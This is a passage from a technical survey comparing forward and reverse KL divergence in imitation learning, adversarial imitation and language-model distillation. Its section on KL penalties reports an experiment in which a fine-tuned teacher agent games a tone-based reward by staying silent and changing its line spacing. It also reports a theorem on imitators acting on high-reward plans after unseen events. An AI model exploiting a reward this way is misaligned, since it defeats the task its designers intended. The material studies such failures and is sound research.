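Ratio caps also have trouble with repeated decisions, because the ratios multiply. If demonstrators make each of six consecutive choices 10% of the time, they produce the whole sequence once in a million tries, but an agent with a cap of 10 at each step can produce it every time. MIRI mentions that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers to behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to repeated decisions by assuming that costs are independent, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for computing the policy. Without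 an assumption like this, the cap has to apply to whole episodes.

### What log-loss cloning guarantees

The bounds so far take the divergence as given. Behavior cloning minimizes a loss on a finite log, so it needs a further result that connects the log to the divergence. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, supply one for cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is the maximum-likelihood training described earlier. Their measure is the squared Hellinger distance between the agent's and the expert's distributions over whole episodes:

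H² = Σ (√p − √q)²

It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 2. If the policy class is a finite set of N policies and contains the expert, then with probability at least 1 − δ the cloned policy satisfies

H² ≤ 2 log(N / δ) / n

where n is the number of recorded episodes. Take a million candidate policies, 1,000 episodes and 99% confidence. The bound is about 0.037, and the sorting argument works for the Hellinger distance as well, so something that never happens in the expert's episodes happens in at most 3.7% of the agent's. This figure covers an entire episode, however long it is. Getting the ceiling down to one in 100,000 would take about 3.7 million episodes.

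Foster and colleagues bound the Hellinger distance instead of the forward KL, which cloning minimizes, because the log loss is unbounded. For example, a candidate policy might match the expert exactly, except that it gives zero probability to something the expert does in one episode out of 10,000. A log of 1,000 episodes has a 90% chance of containing no example of this behavior, in which case it contains no evidence against the candidate. The candidate's forward KL is infinite, but its squared Hellinger distance is only 0.0001.

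The Hellinger distance is also symmetric, so with finite data the guarantee for cloning limits added and omitted behavior equally. Forward KL strictly penalizes dropping a mode, but this doesn't protect modes too rare to appear in the data. Cloning does have a guarantee against inventing actions, even though forward KL is supposed to be the direction that permits them.

When demonstrators disagree, reward is harder to guarantee than support. Foster and colleagues prove that the loss in reward shrinks like 1/n for an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, but only like 1/√n for an expert who chooses at random. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on the 1/√n rate in general, even one that queries the expert during training. This is because a squared Hellinger distance of 0.037 allows a never-taken action at most 3.7% of the time, but allows an even split between left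 and right to drift to 69% and 31%. If the route the agent now takes less often earns more reward, the drift lowers reward even though the agent takes only actions the demonstrators took.

These guarantees depend on the assumption that the policy class contains the expert. The single Gaussian in the steering example violates it, and there the cloned policy drives into the obstacle 38% of the time, however much data it is trained on. Foster and colleagues say their results extend to classes that miss the expert, but they leave a thorough study of that case to others.

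The assumption can fail for a group of demonstrators even when the class contains each member's policy. In the paper's setting, one expert generates all the episodes and chooses each action based only on the current state. No such expert can reproduce the combined behavior of the earlier pair of drivers, each of whom keeps to one side past both obstacles. The guarantee would apply if the policy's input included the driver's identity or enough of the history to infer it.

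### Asking the demonstrator when unsure

Foster and colleagues' bound shrinks only as fast as the log of demonstrations grows, and an agent has to act before the bound is small. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) let the agent defer to the demonstrator when it is unsure. Their setting is also harder, because the environment never resets and there is no separate training phase.

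The imitator assigns weights to a set of candidate models of the demonstrator and updates them by Bayes' rule whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step it selects models in descending order of weight, for as long as the next model's weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and those already selected. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any selected model assigns it. If the models assign different probabilities, these minimums add up to less than one, and the imitator uses the remainder as its probability of asking the demonstrator.

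Suppose two top models remain for a driver approaching an obstacle. One predicts left and right equally often, and the other predicts left 90% of the time. The imitator takes each action with the lower of the two probabilities, so it goes left with probability 0.5 and right with probability 0.1. It asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability of 0.4. If even one top model gives driving into the obstacle zero probability, the imitator never does so on its own.

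As long as the true demonstrator is among the top models, the imitator's own probability for any action is at most the demonstrator's. Queries, which happen with probability θ, add θ times the demonstrator's probability. So on any single step, the imitator is at most 1 + θ times as likely as the demonstrator to take a given action, and the bound on this ratio approaches 1 as queries become rarer. If the demonstrator takes an action with probability one in a million, the imitator takes it with probability below two in a million.

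The paper's theorems turn this into guarantees for the imitator's whole lifetime. The true demonstrator stays among the top models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its initial weight. The expected sum of θ³ over all time is finite, so the imitator may never stop asking but asks less and less often. The reverse KL from the demonstrator over t steps grows no faster than t^(2/3), so the per-step average goes to zero. An event that is unlikely enough under the demonstrator remains unlikely under the imitator.

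The constants behind these results are enormous, and the limit on unlikely events improves only with a power of the logarithm of the demonstrator's probability. With two actions, an initial weight of one half on the true demonstrator and α = 1%, the limit falls below 1% at the first step only for events that the demonstrator causes less than about once in 10^1000 tries. The simple cap of 1 + θ is much better at that step. The theorem matters for long runs, over which the caps multiply in ways that are hard to control.

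A small simulation in the paper did much better than the theory guarantees. The demonstrator is a travel agent who sends restaurant preferences for three clients, and a client quits once confident that the preferences are wrong. The imitator starts with about half a million possible models. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it queried the demonstrator about 487 times per run, on roughly 4% of the clients' requests, and no client quit. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's bound on the sum of θ³ is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so it doesn't explain this result. The simulation also satisfies the assumption that the true demonstrator is among the imitator's models, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call infeasible in many realistic settings. They add that setting α well requires estimating the true demonstrator's initial weight, and they have no general method for doing so.

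### A KL penalty toward a learned imitator

Many systems combine imitation with rewards. Developers first train an imitator to predict human behavior, then train an agent to earn reward while a reverse KL penalty keeps it close to the imitator. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) write in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that developers trained the leading language models of the time this way. They are concerned that the two steps use opposite directions of KL. Cloning makes KL(demonstrators || imitator) small, and the penalty makes KL(agent || imitator) small, but neither limits KL(agent || demonstrators).

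Suppose demonstrators never stop dead. Under the ceilings from the beginning of this section, an imitator within 0.1 nats of them in forward KL may still stop dead up to 9.5% of the time. An agent within 0.1 nats of the imitator in reverse KL may then do so up to 25% of the time, although its reverse KL from the demonstrators is infinite. Capping the agent's probability of any action at ten times the imitator's would still allow it to stop dead 95% of the time. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post on building quantilizers by drawing many outputs from a generative model and returning the best, also notes that the more samples the quantilizer draws, the more likely it is to find an output that no trusted person would have produced.

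The paper's main theorem gives a reason to doubt that more data would fix the imitator in situations it hasn't met before. The theorem concerns a Bayesian imitator that considers every computable model of the demonstrators and halves a model's initial weight for each extra bit in its program. For any event that has never happened, every model has a twin that makes the same predictions until the event and afterward predicts actions chosen for high reward. Because their predictions match until then, data collected before the event can't favor the original model over its twin.

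The twin's program is longer because it has to recognize the event, compute the reward and search for a good plan. If that took 20 extra bits, the twins would keep about a millionth of the total weight. An agent that behaves like them after the event would then incur a one-time loss of at most 20 log 2, about 13.9 nats. More data doesn't change this loss for a given event. The simplest events pass as data accumulates, but the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

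The 20-bit figure is only an illustration. The paper describes the fixed term as the length of the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements, which would take hundreds of bits in most programming languages. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a budget of 10 or 20 nats fails.

An experiment in the same paper tests budgets of that size. Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned an agent on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model, to play a teacher in a written conversation. The unmodified model played the student and was also the imitator that the agent had to stay close to. The agent earned reward when a classifier rated the student's replies as positive in tone. The experiment capped the KL divergence at 10 or 20 nats for the whole 256-token conversation.

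With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward, and once both sides are silent, staying silent adds almost no KL. The agent also switched to single line spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it used most of its budget on the same strategy but carried it out less completely. GPT-3.5-turbo judged the unmodified model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat agent's in 85%. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 20-nat agent's replies were empty even more often. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to consider total KL rather than KL per token.

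They also argue that the agent diverges more from real people than from the model. Ten nats corresponds to odds of about one in 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 recorded conversations has a teacher who stays silent throughout. This argument is convincing for an agent that is almost always silent. But if an agent is silent in only half of its conversations, the same odds imply a divergence of only 4.3 nats, so the argument is weaker for the 10-nat agent. Four runs used that budget, and the researchers discarded one because its agent earned much less reward. They acknowledge that the experiment does not test one step of the theory, the claim that near-optimal policies are simple, since silence is simple for reasons other than being optimal.

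According to another theorem in the paper, total variation distance would be a worse constraint than KL. Even if the agent had to stay close to the demonstrators themselves, only reward-maximizing actions could gain probability. With a total variation budget of 0.1, an agent can put a tenth of its probability on an action that nobody has ever taken.

Cohen and colleagues propose instead to penalize the agent's reverse KL from the cautious imitator in the 2021 paper. That imitator never gives an action more probability than the true demonstrator does, provided the demonstrator is among its top models. The agent's reverse KL from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its reverse KL from the demonstrator, so a limit on the first also limits the second. The agent then gives zero probability to actions the demonstrator never takes. It must be able to decline to act, because the cautious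 imitator sometimes leaves no action with enough probability. Nobody had a practical way to compute such an imitator when they proposed this, and they were reluctant to recommend an ensemble of models as a substitute where mistakes could be catastrophic.

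## Simulated locomotion and text generation with only the direction changed

The bounds above apply to agents already trained to be close to their demonstrators. They do not show how trained agents change when a designer swaps forward KL for reverse KL and changes nothing else. Few experiments test this cleanly, because methods that differ in KL direction usually differ in other ways too. The closest attempts use simulated walking robots and small language models that imitate larger ones.

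### Matching actions and matching visited states

Before Ghasemipour and colleagues' work, adversarial imitation had outperformed behavior cloning by a wide margin on simulated robots, especially with few demonstrations. Either of the two differences between the methods could explain the gap. Adversarial methods match visited states as well as actions, and their divergences are more mode-seeking than the forward KL used in behavior cloning. Mode-seeking might help an agent with little data.

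The chain rule for KL divergence connects the two. If ρ(s, a) is a state-action distribution and ρ(s) is its distribution over states alone, then

KL(ρ_dem(s, a) || ρ_agent(s, a)) = KL(ρ_dem(s) || ρ_agent(s)) + E_dem[KL(π_dem(·|s) || π_agent(·|s))]

where E_dem averages over the states that demonstrators visit. The last term is the cloning objective. Forward KL over state-action pairs is therefore cloning plus a penalty for neglecting states that demonstrators visit.

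The penalty matters only when the cloned policy is imperfect. If a cloned walker leans slightly too far and reaches a state missing from the log, the cloning term doesn't account for that state. Measuring the penalty requires running the agent, so state matching needs a simulator or a robot that can fall without serious damage.

To tell the two explanations apart, Ghasemipour and colleagues needed an adversarial method that used forward KL. It would match states, which cloning does not do, and its KL direction would differ from that of existing adversarial methods.

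### The rewards behind each direction

Their reverse KL method was adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu and colleagues published in 2018. Like GAIL, it trains a classifier D(s, a) to estimate the probability that a state-action pair came from a demonstrator. The agent then learns by reinforcement learning, with the reward

h = log D − log(1 − D)

The optimal classifier is D = ρ_dem / (ρ_dem + ρ_agent), which makes h equal to log(ρ_dem / ρ_agent). The average of h over the agent's own state-action pairs is −KL(agent || demonstrators), so an agent that raises this reward lowers the reverse KL.

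Ghasemipour and colleagues also derive this from a general method they call f-MAX, which uses the *f-GAN* bound from the earlier sections and rewards the agent with f\*(φ) for each state-action pair. For reverse KL, this is AIRL's reward minus 1. The constant does not affect the optimal policy if every episode has the same length or the same chance of ending at each step.

For forward KL, f-MAX pays ρ_dem / ρ_agent. The average of this over the agent's pairs is always 1, so Ghasemipour and colleagues concluded that it gives the agent nothing to learn from. They replaced AIRL's reward h with −h · exp(h) and called the result FAIRL. With u = ρ_dem / ρ_agent, the new reward is −u log u, and its average over the agent's pairs is

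Σ ρ_agent · (−u log u) = −Σ ρ_dem log(ρ_dem / ρ_agent) = −KL(demonstrators || agent)

The table gives the three rewards for different values of u, assuming a perfect classifier. At u = 0.1, the agent visits a pair ten times as often as the demonstrators do.

| u (demonstrators' rate / agent's rate) | AIRL | GAIL | FAIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.6 | −4.6 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | −2.3 | −2.4 | 0.23 |
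| 0.37 | −1.0 | −1.3 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.3 | −0.10 | −23 |

AIRL rewards the agent for state-action pairs that demonstrators visit more often than it does and penalizes it for pairs it visits more often than they do. GAIL only penalizes the agent, mostly for pairs it visits too often. FAIRL gives a small reward for pairs the agent visits somewhat too often, almost none for pairs it visits far too often, and a large penalty for pairs it visits too rarely. Ghasemipour and colleagues interpret this as making the agent cover the demonstrators' behavior by first spreading over unlikely regions and then moving toward the modes.

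FAIRL's reward is a questionable substitute for forward KL, though. The identity above gives the reward's average under the agent's current behavior, but the agent improves by changing its behavior while the reward stays fixed. A small step toward higher reward reliably lowers the forward KL only if the reward rises with u, so that pairs the agent neglects get more reward. FAIRL's reward rises with u only up to 0.37 and then falls. When the agent nearly matches the demonstrators, the reward is slightly higher for pairs the agent already visits too often, and a small step toward them raises the forward KL.

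f-MAX's reward for forward KL is u, which averages 1 for the current agent but differs from pair to pair. An agent that shifts toward pairs with higher reward lowers the forward KL, so the signal that Ghasemipour and colleagues thought was missing does exist. Ke and colleagues' f-VIM follows an estimate of this reward when it trains with forward KL.

### Four simulated bodies

Ghasemipour and colleagues trained an expert for each of four standard simulated bodies (HalfCheetah, Ant, Walker and Hopper) using Soft Actor-Critic, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards an agent partly for keeping its actions random. They recorded 4, 16 or 32 demonstrations and kept only every twentieth step. At the usual episode length of 1,000 steps, four demonstrations give about 200 state-action pairs. They trained each method with three random seeds, kept the best checkpoint of each run and tested it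 on 50 episodes.

The table shows average returns when the agent takes its most probable action instead of sampling one.

| Demonstrations | Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Cloning | −62 | 82 | 1804 | 1435 |
| 4 | AIRL | 8043 | 6024 | 3979 | 3393 |
| 4 | FAIRL | 7924 | 6607 | 4297 | 3379 |
| 32 | Cloning | 872 | 147 | 726 | 2253 |
| 32 | AIRL | 8347 | 5984 | 4433 | 3425 |
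| 32 | FAIRL | 8302 | 6365 | 4807 | 3428 |
| 32 | DAgger | 8418 | 6978 | 4874 | 3460 |

Both adversarial methods beat cloning everywhere. Ghasemipour and colleagues attribute this to state matching, since FAIRL uses the same KL direction as cloning and still scores thousands of points higher. The doubt about FAIRL's reward weakens this argument, but DAgger's results support the same conclusion. DAgger keeps cloning's forward KL on actions but applies it in states the learner reaches, and its scores are close to those of the adversarial methods. However, it gets far more help from the expert, which labels the states from 8,000 steps after each of 200 training epochs.

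The gap between the two directions is much smaller. FAIRL scored higher than AIRL in nine of the twelve combinations of body and demonstration count, and lower in the other three. On HalfCheetah with four demonstrations, their scores differ by 119 points, but each has a standard deviation of more than 200 across seeds. When the agents sampled their actions, FAIRL scored higher in all twelve. With 32 demonstrations, sampling cut AIRL's Hopper score from 3425 to 2524, while FAIRL's barely changed. This is odd if forward KL makes agents vary their actions more.

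Tuning may explain the difference between AIRL and FAIRL. The researchers searched Soft Actor-Critic's reward scale, which sets how much randomness an agent keeps, from 2 to 16 for AIRL and from 64 to 256 for FAIRL. They also searched different ranges for the classifier's gradient penalty, which keeps its output smooth, so the direction was not quite the only thing that changed. They say that with enough tuning either method can beat the other, and that AIRL works over a wider range of settings. The evidence for that wider range comes from Ant alone, with one seed per setting.

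They leave the effect of direction undecided and say that testing it would need experts with several modes. The expert here is a single policy with one cluster of actions per state, and the student has the same architecture, so the policy class contains the demonstrator, which minimizes every divergence. Ke and colleagues, writing at about the same time, emphasize direction. The two papers are compatible because their experiments used nearly opposite conditions.

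In the same paper, Ghasemipour and colleagues used reverse KL to train agents to match hand-drawn distributions of positions. A simulated point traced a figure eight and a spiral, and a robot arm learned to push a block all around a target region on a table. None of these agents collapsed to one part of its target. But these targets are connected, and the researchers warn that a policy may find it very hard to discover disconnected modes. They add that this shouldn't arise in imitation, because some policy can always produce a real expert's distribution. Even so, an agent still has to find the second mode during training.

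Later adversarial work often kept reverse KL. Chang, Huang and colleagues (2024) give three reasons for using it in *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting*: Ke and colleagues' argument for mode-seeking, reverse KL's averaging over states the agent itself visits, and the use of the same divergence in their baselines. The second reason is about state matching more than direction, since forward KL over state-action pairs also penalizes a mismatch in states. Their agent picks one policy from a weighted collection at the start of each episode and keeps it throughout, so it could copy the earlier pair of drivers who each keep to one side.

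### A small language model as the imitator

Distillation trains a small language model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. In imitation-learning terms, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The teacher is a demonstrator that gives an exact probability for every action in any state. This removes the main obstacle to reverse KL, which is that logs of human behavior don't contain those probabilities. The drawback is that there is only one demonstrator, although it may well give substantial probability to several quite different answers.

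In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) argued for reverse KL in text generation. The distribution of good answers to an open-ended question has many more modes than a small student can express. As in the steering example, forward KL then leads the student to put probability on text the teacher would almost never write, while reverse KL lets it concentrate on answers it can produce.

MiniLLM reports that its students, which had 120 million to 7 billion parameters, gave better answers than students trained with standard distillation methods on every dataset, with a negligible loss of diversity. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of KL direction. The standard methods minimized forward KL on text from the teacher or from people, while MiniLLM trains mostly on the student's own text. It also starts from a student already fine-tuned on human answers and adds a separate loss to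 preserve general language ability.

Some of Gu and colleagues' other changes repair failures of plain reverse KL over whole answers. The students tended toward empty responses, and small ones produced repeated phrases that received high scores from the teacher. If the teacher ends its answer immediately one time in 1,000, a student that always does so has a reverse KL of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. That is lower than the 10 nats of a student that writes 100 tokens with a divergence of 0.1 nats each. The empty response is a real mode of the teacher's distribution, but a very small one that is easy to copy, and the silent teacher in Cohen and colleagues' experiment exploited something similar. Gu and colleagues normalized the score by length and drew each training token from a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student.

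### Separating the divergence from the text

At the level of whole answers, the choice of direction also determines whose text the student trains on, because forward KL averages over the teacher's answers and reverse KL over the student's. Generalized knowledge distillation (GKD), which Agarwal and colleagues proposed in 2023, removes this constraint by comparing next-token distributions, so either model can write the text and any divergence can be used at each token. *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation* (2026) describes forward KL on the student's own text as one common use of GKD's approach. Zucchet and Linderman write in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* (2026) that researchers also use a generalized Jensen-Shannon divergence, with a weight that interpolates between the two directions.

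*E²-OPSD* (2026) notes that reverse KL remains a common choice when the student writes its own training text. A 2025 post by Kevin Lu and Thinking Machines Lab combines reverse KL with student-written text, following the whole-answer derivation. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) observes that researchers often report better results with reverse KL, and argues that the usual mode-seeking intuition doesn't fully explain the size of the improvement.

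In *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2025, preprint April 2024), Wu, Tao and colleagues reject that intuition for language models. They report that the two directions share an optimum and converge to it after enough training. *SelecTKD* (2025) gives a short proof that both directions have a single stationary point, where the student equals the teacher. The proof treats the student's probabilities as freely adjustable, so it restates the earlier result that all these divergences agree when the policy class contains the demonstrator. A student too small to match its teacher in every context never reaches that point.

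Wu and colleagues add that language models seldom train long enough to converge. Early on, they find, forward KL mostly corrects the tokens that the teacher considers likely and reverse KL the unlikely ones. The gradients show why. The student computes a score, or logit, for each token v before converting the scores to probabilities. If q(v) and p(v) are the student's and teacher's probabilities, the derivatives of the two divergences with respect to the logit are

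forward KL: q(v) − p(v)

reverse KL: q(v) · [log(q(v) / p(v)) − KL(q || p)]

Suppose the student gives a token 1% probability and the teacher gives it 0.01%. The forward KL derivative is 0.0099. The reverse KL derivative is about 0.046 if the overall KL is small, so reverse KL pushes the token down almost five times as hard. If the probabilities are swapped, forward KL pushes the token up as hard as it pushed it down before, but the reverse KL derivative shrinks to about 0.0005 in magnitude. A student trained with reverse KL can therefore be very slow to learn a behavior it doesn't already show, even if it could represent that behavior.

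### What changed when only the direction changed

*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the clearest example of this weakness. Its method trains a model to match a teacher made from the model itself. One experiment replaced forward KL with reverse KL and kept every other setting fixed. On questions about news too recent for the 3-billion-parameter model to have known, accuracy was 38% with forward KL and 11% with reverse KL. On a tool-use task where the model already scored 34% before fine-tuning, the scores were 66% and 56%. The settings came from the main experiments, which used forward KL, so reverse KL might have done better with settings chosen for it.

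*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) also favors forward KL. Distilling a 1.82-billion-parameter model into a 546-million-parameter one gave a loss on real text of 2.42 nats per token with forward KL and 2.70 with reverse KL. That loss averages the student's log-probability over recorded text, which makes it a forward measure, close to the objective the forward student was trained on.

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) used accuracy, a more neutral criterion, in a larger grid of experiments. The researchers distilled an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into a 1-billion-parameter one on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning. They independently varied the KL direction, whose text the student trained on, and the learning rate, with three seeds for each combination. Average accuracy ranged from 71% to 73% across the combinations with forward KL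 and from 35% to 72% across those with reverse KL. The best result was similar whether students trained on their own text (72%) or the teacher's (73%).

Reverse KL was therefore almost as good in its best setting and far less reliable elsewhere. When the researchers stopped clipping large gradients, reverse KL did considerably worse, while forward KL still worked well. The derivatives above are again a plausible explanation. The derivative for forward KL stays between −1 and 1, but the one for reverse KL contains a logarithm that has no limit when the teacher gives a student's token an extremely low probability. The result might change with a longer task or a larger student, since none of the students had more than 1.5 billion parameters. In a longer mathematics task, reverse KL on the student's own text did best at the lower learning rate, but the researchers ran each combination only once.

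Direction also affected how well the students did over repeated attempts. On an arithmetic puzzle, Piskorz and colleagues compared the chance of solving a problem in one attempt with the chance of solving it at least once in ten. Some students trained with forward KL and others trained with reverse KL did about equally well in one attempt, but the forward-KL students did clearly better over ten. This fits the idea that forward KL preserves more ways of solving a problem.

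In another experiment, the researchers told the teacher to reason in Spanish. Students adopted Spanish almost completely in three of the four combinations, but those trained with reverse KL on their own text largely kept answering in English. The researchers suggest that once a student has begun an answer in English, the teacher also assigns high probability to an English continuation, so the student can match the teacher without ever trying Spanish. If so, the student's starting point determined which mode it kept, much as a driver-copying agent can get stuck on the minority's side of the obstacle. This effect kept the students from learning a quirk here, but it would also keep them from learning a behavior that the designers wanted.

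### How random the student becomes

Zucchet and Linderman measure the student's entropy, which is the average of −log q over its own next-token choices and is higher when those choices are more varied. They prove an exact result for forward KL. Language models turn logits into probabilities with a softmax function, and at a minimum of the loss, scaling all the logits up or down slightly can't reduce it. Working this condition through gives

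average entropy of student = average entropy of teacher + remaining forward KL

where the averages are over the training text. A student that can't match its teacher is therefore more random than the teacher by exactly the amount of the mismatch. The steering example follows the same rule: the wide Gaussian's entropy exceeds the drivers' by 0.94 nats, which is its forward KL.

Ordinary training on text also minimizes forward KL, with people as the teacher, so the same rule predicts that a model's entropy equals its training loss. Zucchet and Linderman found that this held closely for OLMo 2 and Pythia, two families of open language models. They infer that these models tend to put probability on text outside the data instead of being overconfident about likely text. But this equality alone doesn't show where the extra randomness goes. A model could also become more random by evening out its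 choices among things people do write, which is harmless by the standard of a bounded agent.

Reverse KL has no such rule. In a small model with one weight matrix shared by many contexts, it made the student less random than the teacher, as expected of a mode-seeking objective. But when there were too many contexts for the matrix, or the teacher spread its probability widely, the student became more random than the teacher. Reverse KL includes a term that rewards the student's entropy, and this term dominates when the teacher's probabilities are nearly uniform. So reverse KL doesn't always pick a mode, even when the policy class is too restricted to match the teacher. Zucchet and Linderman saw no such reversal on average in their full-sized language models.

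Their main experiment distilled Qwen3 models of several sizes into a 600-million-parameter student on mathematics problems, testing each KL direction with each of the two sources of text. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, with either source of text. Training on the student's own text raised entropy slightly, by a third to a half of the effect of KL direction. This is evidence that on-policy training is not the cause of the low diversity of students distilled this way. Each curve comes from a single seed, but the pattern was the same for every teacher.

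The effect can compound when the teacher is a copy of the student with extra information about the task, such as feedback on how to solve it. The feedback makes the teacher less varied, reverse KL makes the student less varied still, and the next teacher comes from that student. In Zucchet and Linderman's runs on chemistry questions, entropy collapsed under reverse KL. A divergence halfway between the two directions kept entropy stable, provided the teacher lagged behind the student instead of changing with it at every step. They also found that one paper on this kind of self-distillation reports using reverse KL, but its code uses forward KL.

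## Adversarial imitation of many walking and driving styles

Each simulated body in Ghasemipour and colleagues' experiments copied one expert with one way of moving. Recordings of several people usually contain several styles, and researchers disagree about how GAIL handles them. Ke and colleagues say it interpolates between modes, while Ghasemipour and colleagues group it with the more mode-seeking methods. *Robust Imitation of Diverse Behaviors* (Wang, Merel and colleagues, 2017) calls it "inherently mode-seeking". They don't all mean the same algorithm by GAIL, so the details of its training matter.

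### How GAIL trains an agent

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, designed the method for a learner that has recorded demonstrations and can practice in the environment, but can't ask the expert for more. Like AIRL, it trains a policy alongside a classifier D(s, a), which estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the demonstrators. (Ho and Ermon label the two sources the other way around, which changes the formulas but not the method.) Training repeats three steps:

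1. Run the current policy and record the state-action pairs it visits.
2. Adjust the classifier to increase E_demonstrators[log D] + E_agent[log(1 − D)], which makes it better at telling the two sources apart.
3. Give each visited pair the reward −log(1 − D), and adjust the policy by reinforcement learning to earn more reward over the rest of the episode.

For the third step, Ho and Ermon use trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies. Without this limit, noise in the reward estimates could change the policy too much at once.

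Suppose drivers pass an obstacle on the left half the time, and the agent currently goes left 80% of the time. A perfect classifier gives D = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.8), or 0.38, for going left and 0.71 for going right. The rewards are then 0.49 and 1.25, so the agent shifts toward the right. Once it goes left half the time, D is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69 on both sides, so the reward no longer favors either side.

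With a perfect classifier, the quantity in step 2 equals twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence minus log 4. The reward in step 3 fits this objective exactly. If u is the demonstrators' rate for a pair divided by the agent's rate, the reward is log(1 + u), and the derivative of the Jensen-Shannon divergence with respect to the agent's probability of that pair is

½ [log 2 − log(1 + u)]

A small step toward higher reward therefore lowers the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

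GAIL's full objective also has an entropy bonus, λ times the entropy of the agent's choices, which can help preserve diversity but also rewards randomness that no demonstrator showed. In the three-action problem, where the expert never takes c, an agent free to choose any probabilities would take c about 0.05% of the time at λ = 0.1 and 18% of the time at λ = 1. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero on every task except Reacher, a task of moving an arm to a target, where they used 0.001. The bonus therefore did almost nothing to protect diversity in the GAIL agents they tested.

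On a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the expert at every dataset size, while behavior cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. On Reacher, cloning needed less data than GAIL. But the expert on each task was a single policy trained by reinforcement learning on that task's cost function, so the results don't show how GAIL performs on demonstrations that mix several styles.

### Adding a style code

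*InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) tests GAIL on demonstrations that mix several policies. In the simplest test, a point moves on a plane at constant speed, and the demonstrations trace three different circle-like paths. Behavioral cloning drifted off the paths. GAIL produced circles but didn't separate the three kinds, and Li and colleagues conclude that it tries to learn an "average policy".

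Their remedy gives the policy an extra input, a code c, which the program draws at random at the start of each run and then keeps fixed. Each value of the code should come to stand for one style. But a policy can ignore an extra input, so a third network, Q, tries to guess the code from the agent's state-action pairs, and the agent earns a bonus when Q succeeds:

bonus = E[log Q(c | s, a)] + H(c)

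Here H(c) is the entropy of the code, and the bonus is a lower bound on the mutual information between the code and the behavior. With two equally likely codes, H(c) is log 2, or about 0.69. If the agent ignores the code, Q can do no better than assign each code probability one half, and the bonus is zero. If the two codes always produce distinguishable behavior, the bonus reaches 0.69.

The bonus rewards styles that differ from each other, whether or not they match the demonstrated ones. Only the adversarial reward keeps them close to the data. Li and colleagues assume that the probabilities of the codes are known before training, and they set them equal. If 80% of drivers passed on the right, two equally likely codes, one for each side, would make the agent pass on the right only half the time.

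The main experiments used TORCS, a car-racing simulator, and the policy saw only camera images and a short memory of its own speed, damage and last two actions. A person recorded 80 trajectories of 100 frames each for two tasks. In one, the driver took a turn in the inside or outside lane, and in the other, passed a car on the left or right. InfoGAIL's two codes mostly corresponded to the two choices. On the passing task, Q assigned 81.9% of the expert's state-action pairs to the correct side without training on labels. K-means clustering reached 55.4%, and a convolutional network, presumably trained with the labels, reached 90.8%.

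Li and colleagues also report that their agent drove 1,227 units of distance on average before a collision, compared with 914 for GAIL and 1,204 for the human driver. None of the agents in that comparison had a style code, so the result doesn't show whether style codes help. The gain came from other changes, including a different adversarial loss and an extra reward for driving fast. An agent rewarded for speed can also drive farther than the person it imitates without imitating them better.

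### Learning styles by likelihood first

Wang and colleagues inferred the style from the demonstration itself. They first trained a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses each demonstration into a short vector, z, and learns to reconstruct the demonstration from it. One network maps the whole sequence of states to z. Two others use z to predict the demonstrator's actions and the next states. The training maximizes a lower bound on the probability of the recorded data, so it is related to behavior cloning and also favors covering every mode.

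A GAIL stage then makes the policy more robust. In each round, the program picks a demonstration, encodes it as z, runs the policy with that z, and updates a classifier that also takes z as input. The reward is the same as in Ho and Ermon's algorithm, but with an upper limit. Wang and colleagues show that an idealized version of this objective is an average of Jensen-Shannon divergences, one for each z. If z removes most of the ambiguity about style, each divergence compares two distributions that have roughly one mode each, so the policy has few modes to average together or drop.

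The demonstrations for a two-legged walker were 1,200 trajectories of 10 seconds, recorded from 60 policies trained at target speeds of −1, 0, 1 and 3 meters per second. This training left the policies with some odd gaits. The autoencoder policy alone imitated some trajectories but did poorly overall. After the adversarial stage, the walker matched the demonstrated speeds much better. For a humanoid with 62 degrees of freedom, the demonstrations were 250 trajectories from six controllers with different styles, such as a "cat" walk and a "drunk" walk. The autoencoder policy already imitated these well, and the adversarial stage mainly kept the humanoid from falling.

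GAIL with the same architecture and settings did badly on the walker data. Wang and colleagues write that it "simply meshes different behaviors together" and shows much less diversity, citing a video as evidence. Their measurements compare the hybrid with its own autoencoder stage, so they don't show how many of the gaits GAIL lost.

*Diverse Imitation Learning via Self-Organizing Generative Models* (2022) learns the modes through a multimodal form of behavior cloning and leaves the GAIL objective unchanged. In its experiments, the method separated modes better than InfoGAIL and a VAE-GAIL hybrid, particularly when the modes were discrete. The developers ran these comparisons themselves, but the results fit the view that training by likelihood preserves modes that adversarial training loses.

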